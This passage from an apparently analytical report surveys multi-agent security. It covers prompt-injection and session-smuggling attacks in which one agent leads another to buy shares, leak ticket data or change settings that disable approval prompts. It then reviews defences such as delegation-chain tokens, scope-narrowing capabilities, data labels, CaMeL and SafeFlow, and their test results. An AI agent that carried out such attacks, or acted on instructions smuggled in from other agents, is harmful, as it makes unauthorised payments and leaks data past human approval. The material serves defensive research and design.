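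Unit 42 says the attack doesn't exploit a flaw in A2A and could work over any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation. It adds that the risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents. It contrasts A2A with MCP, whose servers generally handle each call separately and don't use a language model. That difference may be smaller now that MCP has an optional extension for long-running tasks.

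The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work, because Unit 42 gives no success rates. The share purchase demonstration also relied on the attacker already knowing which tools the financial assistant had. A real attacker would first have to get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one, though Unit 42 considers that a low barrier.

There is no patch for this, so Unit 42 proposes safeguards for developers of such agents. It considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective, if the approval prompt appears somewhere the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the application or a notification on the user's phone. Software could also compare each incoming message with the user's original request and end the exchange if it drifts. This check would probably catch an order for shares in the middle of a news briefing, but it might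 accept a well-chosen question about the user's investments as relevant. Unit 42 also recommends signed agent cards, but these would not stop a genuine agent that has turned malicious.

### The check that each system lacked

| | Form of handoff | What the existing check covered | What went unchecked | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's repository | A comment that started another agent | The account that posted the comment | Whether a maintainer wanted the work | Google removed or hardened the automation |
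| ServiceNow | A task assigned through discovery | The permissions of the user who started the conversation | Who wrote the instruction | ServiceNow updated its documentation |
| Coding agents | A settings file in a shared project | An agent's changes to its own settings | Its changes to another agent's settings | Administrators can lock each agent's settings |
| A2A session | Messages during an open task | No check on the later messages | Whether they served the user's request | Unit 42 recommends approval outside the model's control |

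Ordinary software could close the gaps at Google and in the coding agents without relying on a model's judgment. GitHub records which account posts each comment, so a workflow can ignore comments from an agent's account. An operating system can make every agent's settings read-only.

The ServiceNow and A2A cases are harder because each user had the right to do what the agents did. An administrator is allowed to copy text from one ticket to another, and an investor is allowed to buy ten shares. Neither user had asked for these actions, but a list of permissions doesn't show that.

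Human approval is the most frequently mentioned remedy, and at Google the maintainer's merge was one of the safeguards that limited the damage. It is least reliable for the coding agents, because the attack switches off their approval prompts.

All four attacks depend on someone with bad intentions, so they aren't evidence of how often an agent with a legitimate task gets a peer to do something it isn't allowed to do itself. However, ServiceNow's discovery feature does bring in other agents whenever one can't finish a task alone.

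### Have criminals used these attacks?

None of the four disclosures describes a criminal using the technique, and Unit 42 said it had not seen session smuggling in real attacks. The closest case involved Google's repository. Lisichkin sent Google a log of other people's prompt injection attempts, but at least one of those people was a researcher, and the report does not describe anyone else reaching the restricted agents.

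Some coverage blurs this distinction. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes Pillar's finding as an incident instead of a hazard, on the grounds that the attack demonstrated harm. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the database carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. Lisichkin says the attack ran on a replica, so "hazard" seems the better label.

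*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers have seen criminal and state-backed groups use multi-agent systems to speed up break-ins. Those agents belong to the attackers and work together as intended, so the attackers don't have to trick one of the victim's agents into directing another.

The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. In the ServiceNow test, the permissions log would show an administrator reading one ticket and editing another, both routine actions. A victim of session smuggling would receive the news briefing they asked for and might not discover the share purchase until later.

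### Was Google's repository the first case?

Pillar presents its finding as the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. *Google touché par une première* (Baba Aissa, 2026), an article on the French technology site Numerama, calls it the very first attack of one agent on another in real conditions, though whether that is true depends on what counts as "real".

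Lisichkin's report doesn't show an attack on a live system, because the tests used a replica. Google's repository does show that the weakness existed in software people were using, but so do earlier cases. Rehberger had described the problem in widely used coding agents almost a year before, and AppOmni had used ServiceNow's own agents and default settings about nine months before.

A few weeks earlier, SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reported that the security company Varonis had found flaws in Google's platform for building chatbots. An attacker with basic permissions could insert code into one agent and could potentially control every other agent in the same project. Google fixed the flaws between April and June 2026. The attack did not depend on one agent handing work to another, because the agents shared a computing environment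 where the code could overwrite important files. It is therefore a counterexample to the broadest version of Pillar's claim, but not to a claim about handoffs.

A narrower claim may well be correct, namely that Pillar was the first to publicly document a path from one agent to a more privileged one that outsiders with no special access could use inside a named organization's own live automation. Even this is hard to verify, because companies have little reason to publish such problems when they find them privately. Lisichkin's *I'll just call you*, a poster abstract for the DEF CON security conference, more carefully describes the finding as "one of the first documented" paths of its kind, which is consistent with the earlier cases.

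## Can credentials carry the original authority from agent to agent?

At Google and ServiceNow, the software checked that the account was valid, but the instruction came from somebody else. A credential can carry more than an account name. When A asks B for a refund, A could attach signed evidence of who authorized it, which agents passed the request along and what limits they set. Engineers already have most of the tools to build this. The protection it gives the company depends on how the payment system handles a request from B that lacks the evidence.

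### From a bearer token to a list of actors

The simplest credential is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. If one ends up in a log, whoever reads the log can use it until it expires. A bearer token also doesn't show which agents a request passed through. If A forwarded its own token to B, the payment system would receive A's token with no indication that B was using it.

In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe a way to keep track of both the original person and the agent acting for her. The agent sends the token it received to an authorization server, which issues a new token for the next service the agent needs to call. The exchange can use impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the person, so the next service can't distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, the token names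 her as the subject and, in a field called "act", the agent as the actor.

One "act" field can contain another, so a token can list a whole chain. Suppose Maria, a manager on the payments team, authorizes a refund, and the request passes through A to B. The token that B presents could include these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
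  }
}
```

The outermost actor, B, is using the token now, and A acted before it.

The standard doesn't let the payment system use most of this evidence. When deciding whether to allow access, a service must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". The payment system can therefore refuse a request because B is making it, but not because A was in the chain. A rule about A has to apply earlier, when A asks the authorization server for a token. A token can support such a rule with a field called "may_act", which names who is allowed to act for the subject.

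The standard also doesn't require the authorization server to narrow the token's scope at each exchange, although the server may do so. Muruaga points out that recording a delegation chain doesn't narrow the authority passed along it. A token could list Maria, A and B correctly and still carry Maria's full refund rights at every step.

The list is also only as reliable as the server that writes it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a setup in which a company's sign-on server adds one level of "act" for each agent and signs the result. The paper calls this a complete, cryptographically bound trail, but the agents don't sign their own steps. The setup is also easy to get wrong, most commonly by checking whether the first token was meant for the gateway when it was meant for the agent.

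Different companies may have no single server that they all trust to keep the list. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across token types.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), proposes six standard ways to preserve the chain. In the April version, which appeared through the IETF (2026), the option a company chooses determines whether the next service sees the whole chain, part of it, only the current actor or nothing. The draft also defines when a service may rely on the earlier actors, which would remove the main obstacle in the original standard.

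### Tokens that only their holder can use

A stolen token is less dangerous if it works only with a private key. Two existing standards, DPoP and mutual TLS, bind tokens to keys this way. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft of a new protocol for agents, goes further and has the agent sign every request with its own key.

This protection depends on keeping the key and the agent's identity safe. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built an authorization system with key-bound tokens and attacked it. A stolen token was useless on its own, but it worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

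In the refund example, B rightfully holds its token and key, so a check on who holds them succeeds whether or not the refund is legitimate.

### Tokens that can only shrink

Modern versions of the capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, let the holder add restrictions to the token before passing it on, without contacting its issuer. The Agent Identity Protocol (*AIP*, Prakash 2026) builds on Biscuit, a token format that works this way. Whoever grants the authority signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations. Each agent that delegates the work then adds and signs a block that names the next agent and narrows the scope.

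Suppose Maria's approval system issues a token for one refund, and A passes the work to B. B then asks D to check whether the customer's bank account is still open. Let $Scope(i)$ be the set of actions that hop $i$ allows.

| Hop | Who signs | Scope | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maria to A | Maria's approval system | Refund up to EUR 500 on order 7731; read this customer's record | Sets the upper limit |
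| 2. A to B | A | Refund up to EUR 400 on order 7731; read this customer's record | Passes: the limit fell and nothing is new |
| 3. B to D | B | Read this customer's record | Passes: the refund right is gone |

At each hop, the verifier checks that

$$Scope(i+1) \subseteq Scope(i).$$

A limit of EUR 400 passes the check because a limit of EUR 500 already allows every refund up to EUR 400. If A had written EUR 600, the check would fail at hop 2.

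The same check would stop the payout theft, in which a ticket led B to have D change the customer's bank account. B could write a block that gives D the right to change the account, and B's signature would be valid. But the records system would reject the token because that right isn't in $Scope(2)$.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) separates the authority to cause an action from the authority to perform it directly. For example, a customer who pays for something can cause a bank transfer without access to the bank's systems. Under this approach, Maria can give A the authority to cause one refund on one order even though A has no refund tool, and B carries it out. The Android rule would not allow this.

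Someone still has to issue the token's first block. If Maria does this by hand for every refund, B saves her little work. Ordinary code could issue it after finding a duplicate charge in the payment records, but that is much the same as offering the narrow operation refund_duplicate_charge. The token is more useful when one system approves the refund, another pays it and several agents pass the request between them.

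A valid chain doesn't make the reason for the refund true, either. If the fraudster convinces Maria, every signature is still genuine and every scope is still narrower than the last. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where the content came from, and want the final decision to use both.

The budget in an AIP token also has a gap, because it caps the token but the verifier doesn't add up what the agent has spent. B could present the same token twice and refund EUR 400 each time, unless the payment system keeps count. A short lifetime limits this reuse but doesn't prevent it.

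Prakash tested AIP with six kinds of attack, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, but it has no rule against the other two, which were delegating more often than allowed and leaving out the reason for a delegation. The comparison therefore confirms that AIP enforces its own rules, but provides little evidence about attacks that stay within them. Prakash lists misuse within the granted scope, including by colluding agents, among the things AIP does not prevent.

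AIP adds little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and AIP took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds in a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prakash ran all the tests on one machine, so a real network would add delays.

How a design stores its chain matters more as the chain gets longer. *CAPMAS* (2026) compared chains of up to 25 hops. Adding a restriction to a capability token increased its size by 119 bytes per hop, while wrapping each signed token inside the next increased the total size by about 33 percent per hop, until it approached 2 MB. Either method would work for the refund's three hops.

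### Who signs, who can check and what the check enforces

Like AIP, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) and AgentCap use signatures to connect an agent's action to an earlier grant, but they protect the refund in quite different ways.

| | AIP | HDP, version 0.1 | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the original grant | The person or system that gives the authority | An issuer, on a record that names the person | A policy engine, after approving a tool call |
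| Who signs each delegation | The agent that delegates | The issuer | The agent that delegates |
| Who can verify the chain | Anyone who can obtain the signers' public keys | Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier | The gateway in front of the tools |
| What happens if a hop widens the scope | The verifier rejects it | HDP doesn't check | The gateway rejects it |
| Where it applies | Chains of agents, including over A2A | Chains of agents in one session | Parent to child in one session |

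*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) provides a signed record but does not enforce permissions. The issuer signs the person's identity, a description of what they authorized and any limit on the number of hops. Each later entry names an agent and summarizes what it intends to do. Its signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody can delete or change one without breaking the chain. A verifier can check all of this offline.

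If B issued a refund with no HDP record, an auditor would notice the gap. But HDP doesn't compare B's action with what Maria authorized, and it can't detect when a malicious ticket has misled an honest agent into writing a false summary.

In HDP's first version, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a signature proves that the issuer recorded a step but not that the named agent took it. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version. In AIP, agents already sign with their own keys, so a payments investigator could show that A's key signed the delegation to B.

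Prakash describes AIP's narrowing as cryptographically enforced, but a signature alone doesn't stop A from writing a wider scope. AIP's stronger protection therefore depends on the verifier comparing the blocks and rejecting the token if the scope has widened. In *INTERSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticize AIP and similar designs for relying on this kind of policy evaluation while an agent is working. They propose putting the limits in credentials signed before the agent starts, so that a later policy mistake couldn't widen them. The paper includes no performance tests, and a service would still have to check the credential before it acted.

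Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place the check at a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The model proposes a call, and a policy engine decides whether to sign a token for it. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A child's token must keep the parent's action $a$ and resource $r$, while its number of calls $b$ and expiry time $e$ cannot grow and its remaining delegation depth $d$ must fall:

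$$a'=a,\quad r'=r,\quad b'\le b,\quad e'\le e,\quad d'<d.$$

The gateway also tracks how many calls remain, which closes the gap in AIP's budget. On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 33.2 percent to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.6 to 5.1 percent with the older GPT-4o. Without any attack, the task completion rate fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 with GPT-4o.

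The evidence on delegation comes from a set of scripted tests, smaller than the benchmark, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. The benchmark figures are not mainly evidence about delegation, because the benchmark doesn't test authority passing through a chain of agents and AgentCap also checks whether sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, came only from untrusted text.

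Agents can exchange messages freely, but the design deliberately lets authority pass only from parent to child within a session. Suresh and Gao write, "Communication therefore does not imply authority". If A and B are peers, A's message gives B no new rights, but B can still use any rights of its own that the policy allows. The rule keeps A from passing its authority to B, but the danger in the refund case is that A gets B to use B's authority on A's behalf. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently administered agents to future work.

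### Fifteen attacks on an A2A workflow

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), a paper from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), tests how well a chain of this kind works over A2A. The test uses a synthetic health insurance claim with four participants acting in a fixed order: a reimbursement client starts the request, a patient agent sets out what it authorizes, a hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides on it.

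The researchers added protections in steps and compared four configurations.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, only the A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization, carried from hop to hop | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

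In the last configuration, the signature on each request shows who sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. The evidence from C2 separately shows what the earlier participants authorized. It contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the authorization, the path through the agents, an expiry time and a number that works only once. If someone changes the amount but not the evidence, the hash no longer matches.

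Donno and colleagues tried 15 attacks, and the system rejected 14. They impersonated a sender; altered the request, its caller information and its evidence; and changed each of five authorization fields, including the amount and the beneficiary. They also added an unauthorized agent, replaced the final destination, widened an agent's scope, reused old requests and evidence, and presented expired evidence.

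It also accepted all 400 normal runs and rejected all 500 runs in which the researchers repeated five of the attacks. These checks always give the same answer for the same input, so the repetitions don't show how the system would handle a new kind of attack. The processing times exclude network traffic, and 5 percent of normal runs in the full configuration took longer than 13.2 ms, which is still a short wait for a payment.

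The attack that succeeded was the widened scope. The researchers added the right to approve reimbursements to what the patient agent had passed to the hospital agent. The software that checks the path accepted this, because it compares only the participants, their order and the final destination. In their notation, a valid path $D$ does not guarantee attenuation:

$$VerifyPath(D)=1 \;\not\Rightarrow\; Scope_{i+1} \subseteq Scope_i.$$

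The test covered this part of the software in isolation. In the complete system, an outsider couldn't have widened the scope without a secret key that protects the evidence, but several of the agents have that key.

### How EUR 120 became EUR 9,000

C2 protects its evidence with an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. The receiver computes the code again with the same key and compares the two. This reveals changes made by anyone without the key, but anyone who can check a code can also create one.

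In a separate experiment, the researchers assumed that the hospital agent was malicious. It legitimately had both the shared key and its own signing key. The hospital agent raised the limit authorized by the patient agent from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, computed a new hash and added its usual entry to the delegation path. It then used the shared key to compute a new HMAC and signed a fresh request to the insurance agent, and the request passed every check.

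The HMAC showed only that someone with the shared key had produced the evidence, so it couldn't show that the patient agent had authorized EUR 9,000.

If the patient agent instead signed the EUR 120 limit with its own private key, the insurance agent could verify the signature with the public key, but neither it nor the hospital agent could create one. Changing the limit would invalidate the signature.

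The hospital agent could still add its own signed statement claiming a limit of EUR 9,000. Both signatures would be valid, so the insurance agent would have to compare the two limits and reject the higher one. The system needs both separate signatures, which stop the hospital from rewriting the patient's limit, and this scope check, which stops it from adding a higher one. Neither would detect the hospital claiming EUR 120 for a treatment it never gave.

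Donno and colleagues suggest several designs that would meet these requirements, including signed statements at every hop and capabilities that an intermediary can only narrow, but they note that such designs need more work on credentials, keys or policies. A shared key isn't always a mistake. Dantuluri and Sundi also use HMACs, but only their central broker has the key, so the agents can't forge anything with it. HDP's first version would have the NTNU problem if a company gave its agents copies of the issuer's key.

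### What if B uses its own credential?

Each design so far depends on the final service checking the chain. But B has a standing permission from the payments team, and the payment system may accept that permission instead.

Suppose A holds a token that lets it only read tickets and post notes. It attaches the token to a message requesting a refund from B. B's model outputs a refund call, B's software submits it with B's own credential, and the payment system issues the refund. The delegation chain attached to A's message may be valid, with every scope narrower than the one before, but it had no effect on the payment. Binding B's credential to a key wouldn't prevent this, because B has the key.

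Gallo expresses this in terms of an operation $o$, a resource $r$ and a lineage $\ell$, the sequence of steps that caused the operation. If a payment system ignores the lineage, its decision $V$ must be the same for any two lineages:

$$V(o,r,\ell)=V(o,r,\ell').$$

Suppose Maria authorized one refund and another began with a malicious ticket. In both cases, agent B asks to refund the same order with the same credential, so a system that checks only the credential has to allow both or refuse both.

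Gallo proves from this that a system can't have all of the following:

- The final service ignores the lineage when it decides.
- An agent may hold authority of its own as well as authority that came with a request.
- No request can cause an action that the request itself has no authority for.

B's refund right satisfies the second condition. If the payment system also ignores lineage, it will accept that right even when A asked for the refund without having the authority to do so, which violates the third. Gallo drops the first condition by having the final service check the lineage. He considers dropping the second impractical because services legitimately need their own permissions.

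B does have such a need, because some refunds bounce and the payments team may want B to retry them overnight. No customer or support agent asks for these retries, so B has no chain from A to present. The following table compares the effects of different rules at the payment system.

| What the payment system requires | A asks without refund authority | A has a grant for this order | B retries a bounced refund |
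|---|---|---|---|
| B's own credential | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Either B's credential or a valid chain | Pays if B uses its own credential | Pays | Pays |
| A valid chain for every payment | Refuses | Pays | Refuses, unless the payments team starts a chain for it |
| A valid chain for new refunds, B's credential only for retries | Refuses | Pays | Pays |

The mistake in the second row is probably the easiest to make. A company that adds chained tokens might keep the old credential working so that nothing breaks. The chain is then optional, and a malicious request can go through without one. The last row seems best for the refund agent. The payments team would have to replace B's general right to issue refunds with a narrow right to retry payments that someone has already approved.

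Reid and colleagues describe a related trick, in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent to take the forbidden action. Whether this works depends on the same choice. It fails if the new agent gets all of its authority from a chained token, because the new agent then has no more authority than the first, but it still works if the new agent also starts with a company credential.

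Requiring a chain leaves one weakness. Gallo proves that the confused deputy can't occur in a valid chain under his rules, but acknowledges that an agent could mistake someone else's request for its own idea and start a new chain from its own permissions. For example, a ticket might lead B to record a new refund as a retry, and the request would go through under B's own credential. Gallo leaves this problem to future work.

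Ordinary code can reduce it in two places. The payment system can check that a retry matches an earlier refund that failed. The software that runs B can also attach A's token to every tool call B makes while handling A's message, so B's model doesn't choose the credential. If B saves the request for later, the software has to save the token with it, as Quire allows for phone apps.

### Who decides what the resource will accept?

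Hardt's AAuth leaves this choice to the resource, meaning the service the agent wants to use. In the simplest mode, the resource verifies the agent's signature and decides based on who the agent is. This is more secure than a copied API key, but it handles the refund in the same way as the first row of the table. The payment system verifies that the request came from B and pays.

In a stricter mode, the payment system responds to B's request by demanding an authorization token. B takes the demand to a person server, which represents the person or organization B works for and handles their consent. If they consent, B gets a token for the scope the payment system requested. The payment system can then apply its own rules before it pays. A resource can also send the decision to a separate access server that enforces its policies.

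This mode requires consent as well as B's identity. But B's own credentials name the person server, so the consent probably comes from the payments team rather than from anyone on A's side. That is the right team to decide on refunds, as long as it knows why B is asking. If the team has told its server to approve every refund up to EUR 500, the extra step makes no difference to those refunds.

AAuth's optional missions could help. A mission is a description, approved by a person, of what the agent is supposed to do. The person server compares each new request with the mission and the log of earlier requests. If Maria approved a mission to refund order 7731, a request to change a payout account would look out of place. The person server may use a human or an AI to judge this, so the result is less predictable than comparing two scopes.

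### What existing standards and products cover

Dantuluri and Sundi list eight requirements for delegation between agents. The token must be traceable to a person, carry less authority at each hop, work only for its holder and expire quickly. The other four requirements are key rotation, revocation, an audit log that nobody can secretly alter, and decisions made outside the model. They compared nine standards with this list and found that none meets all eight. The table gives their judgment on the points that matter most for B.

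| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Narrows scope at each hop | Works only for its holder | Decides outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

These are the researchers' readings of the specifications, and some are debatable. For example, the paper credits Biscuit with decisions outside the model, but also says that this depends on how a company deploys a standard and that no standard requires it. Two of the paper's tables are also inconsistent about key rotation, revocation and audit in MCP. The general conclusion seems sound, because a company can combine token exchange, key binding and capabilities, but no standard describes how to combine them for handoffs between agents.

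Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found that none of the three frameworks meets any of the eight requirements by default. None is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add one. The researchers also read the July 28, 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules, which do better because they tie a token to one server, so an agent can't reuse it at another. But the rules don't narrow authority when one agent delegates to the next.

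Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that sits between agents and their tools. At each delegation, it issues a short-lived token that has a narrower scope and works only for the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised child agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed along a broad bearer token. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision.

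The simulation follows authority down from a primary agent to the agents it delegates to, so it doesn't settle the case of B. If the payments team gives B a separate grant for refunds of up to EUR 500, A's request for EUR 400 is within that grant, and the broker would presumably allow it. The broker could protect the payment only if B's refund authority had to come from A's request. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or built it into the frameworks they studied. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in the gap they describe.

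Many deployed systems lack much simpler protections. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 agent products signed its requests cryptographically. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues' study of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40 percent of which offered tools without authentication. If the payment tool were one of those unauthenticated tools, A could call it directly, without B.

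## Can labels on data show where a request came from?

A signed delegation chain can prove that Maria authorized a refund and that A passed the request to B, but it can't show what made A send it. If a stranger's ticket leads A to misuse a real grant, every signature is still valid. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, describe the same limit in network security. It can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but the message may still contain an injected instruction. The verified origin can also disappear once the receiving agent takes the text into its context or memory, so they want it to stay attached to the content.

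Information-flow control, the general method for this, attaches labels to data, carries them into whatever an agent derives from the data, and checks them before an action. A confidentiality label limits who may receive the data, and a customer's payment history needs one because it is accurate but private. The ticket needs an integrity label, which limits what the data may influence, because anyone could have written it.

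### Carrying a label from the ticket to the refund

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, put both kinds of label into a pair $(R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $t$ is a trust level. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps only the readers permitted for both and takes the lower trust level:

$$(R_1,t_1)\wedge(R_2,t_2)=(R_1\cap R_2,\ \min(t_1,t_2)).$$

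*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that language models mix all their inputs, so it is hard to tell which input shaped a given output. APPA takes the cautious option of keeping one running label for everything the agent has read in a session.

In the refund example, text from strangers has trust level 0, instructions from staff have level 1 and payment records have level 2. Neither team's instructions contain anything secret, but the payment record includes a fraud score that the customer is not allowed to see.

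| Step | Label of the new data | Running label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A starts with the support team's instructions | ({customer, support, payments}, 1) | ({customer, support, payments}, 1) |
| A reads C's report on the ticket | ({customer, support, payments}, 0) | ({customer, support, payments}, 0) |
| B, which also started at level 1, reads A's message | ({customer, support, payments}, 0) | ({customer, support, payments}, 0) |
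| B reads the payment record | ({support, payments}, 2) | ({support, payments}, 0) |

Suppose the refund tool requires a trust level of at least 1. B is at 0, so the software blocks the refund. It also blocks B from emailing the customer a confirmation, because she is no longer a permitted reader.

The label can distinguish a refund that Maria started from one that a ticket started, which B's credential could not. But it can't distinguish the honest ticket from the fraudulent one, because strangers wrote both. Reading the payment record proves the double charge but doesn't raise the trust level, which stays at the lower of 0 and 2. Kravchenko and colleagues prove more generally that once a call fails a trust or reader requirement, further reading can't clear it.

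The part of the label that lists permitted readers would have helped in AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, where the administrator's permissions covered every step of the theft. A label check would have blocked copying the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, because the attacker could read the ticket but was not a permitted reader of the text.

The timing of the check matters too. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. If the software checks only the label the agent has before the call, it allows the email, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet. APPA uses what the developer has declared about the tool's results to work out the label the call would produce, and checks that label before the call. It then checks the actual result before the model sees it.

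APPA tracks a single agent and the child branches it starts, so the table extends it to messages between peer agents. A's software would have to send the running label with the message, and B's software would have to apply it.

### Writing the plan before reading the ticket

B's trust level drops because its model reads a stranger's words. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps those words away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A planning model sees only the user's instruction and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out every possible step. A second model, which has no tools, handles untrusted text, for instance by extracting an order number from a ticket. A special interpreter runs the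 program, tracks which values depend on which data, and can check each tool call against a policy.

An injected instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan. It can still affect the values a step uses, and the policies are meant to guard against that.

CaMeL protects one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a malicious instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The first agent fetched the data and the orchestrator summarized it, both as planned. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data became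 trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

They also prove that the problem is general. If agents can run any of their tools and use the result in a request to another agent, any hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted source has some user request that lets untrusted data shape an agent's plan.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. The difference looks like this when A writes to B:

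```
# CaMeL inside each agent, ordinary message between them
ask_B("Handle this refund request: " + report)

# multi-CaMeL
ask_B("Refund the order in 'order' if the records show two charges.",
      variables={"order": order_number})
```

B's planning model reads the sentence but never the contents of the variable. The interpreter rejects any message whose text depends on a tool's output, so A can't put part of the ticket in the sentence. Values in the second channel keep the record of where they came from.

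To test this, the researchers split the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among specialist agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
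| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Using CaMeL inside each agent already stopped nearly every attack. The evidence that the second channel adds protection comes from about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all against the two models that were weakest without a defense. But all of these attacks used boundary laundering, and an attacker who knew about that gap would presumably target it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defense, which the researchers say may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than general immunity.

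Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, which tests an orchestrator and four specialists on industrial maintenance questions, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Tasks usually failed because the planning model had committed to a program before seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step when a result requires one.

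The tests ran without any security policies, so they measured only whether untrusted text could add steps to the plan. Untrusted text can still affect which of the planned steps run. If B's program pays whenever the ticket reports a double charge, the fraudster can report one in her ticket and B will pay her without any change to the plan. The condition in the example above is safer because it depends on the payment records. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that the interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, such as a value that depends on which branch the program took.

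CaMeL doesn't help when A contacts B on its own initiative. Suppose the support team tells A to clear the ticket queue, and A's planning model writes a program that requests refunds from B. The sentence B receives then comes entirely from trusted text. A running label like APPA's would at least record that A had read a ticket. Neither method checks whether A may request refunds, so B still needs the payments team's list of operations that A may request.

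Peters-Gill and colleagues leave handoffs between peers to future work. In their hierarchy, each agent has one parent and treats it as its user, which settles whose sentences count as instructions. Between peers, there may be no single agent at the top, and information can travel in loops or wait in a shared folder. They suggest that peers should follow the hierarchy's principle that passing information from one agent to another must never raise the trust placed in it.

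### Checking the whole path before the last step

In the payout theft, a ticket led B to have D change a customer's bank account, and B then issued a refund to the new account. Each step was plausible on its own. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense designed for sequences like this, which evaluates the steps together just before the one that can't be undone.

SafeFlow builds a graph as the agents work. Its nodes are tasks, messages, tool calls and the agents' states, and its edges show which of them led to which. SafeFlow attaches risk labels to the nodes and copies them along the edges, even when an agent summarizes or rewrites something. Of the seven default labels, two mark protected sources (such as credentials), four mark risky actions (such as sending data outside), and one marks text that tries to override the agents' instructions.

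Dai and colleagues describe a request to read a file of login settings, extract a token and email it out. One agent reads the file, a second rewrites the relevant part and a third prepares the email, which SafeFlow holds as a draft. The credentials label stays on the text from the first agent to the third, where it is combined with the label for sending data outside. That combination is on a list of forbidden paths, so SafeFlow discards the email.

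A held action goes ahead only if the task requires it, its target is authorized and its path isn't forbidden. Language models assign some of the labels and gather the evidence, but the decision follows fixed rules, and no explanation from a model can remove a label.

The evaluation used 440 harmful workflows, 110 from each of four public benchmarks, together with harmless tasks.

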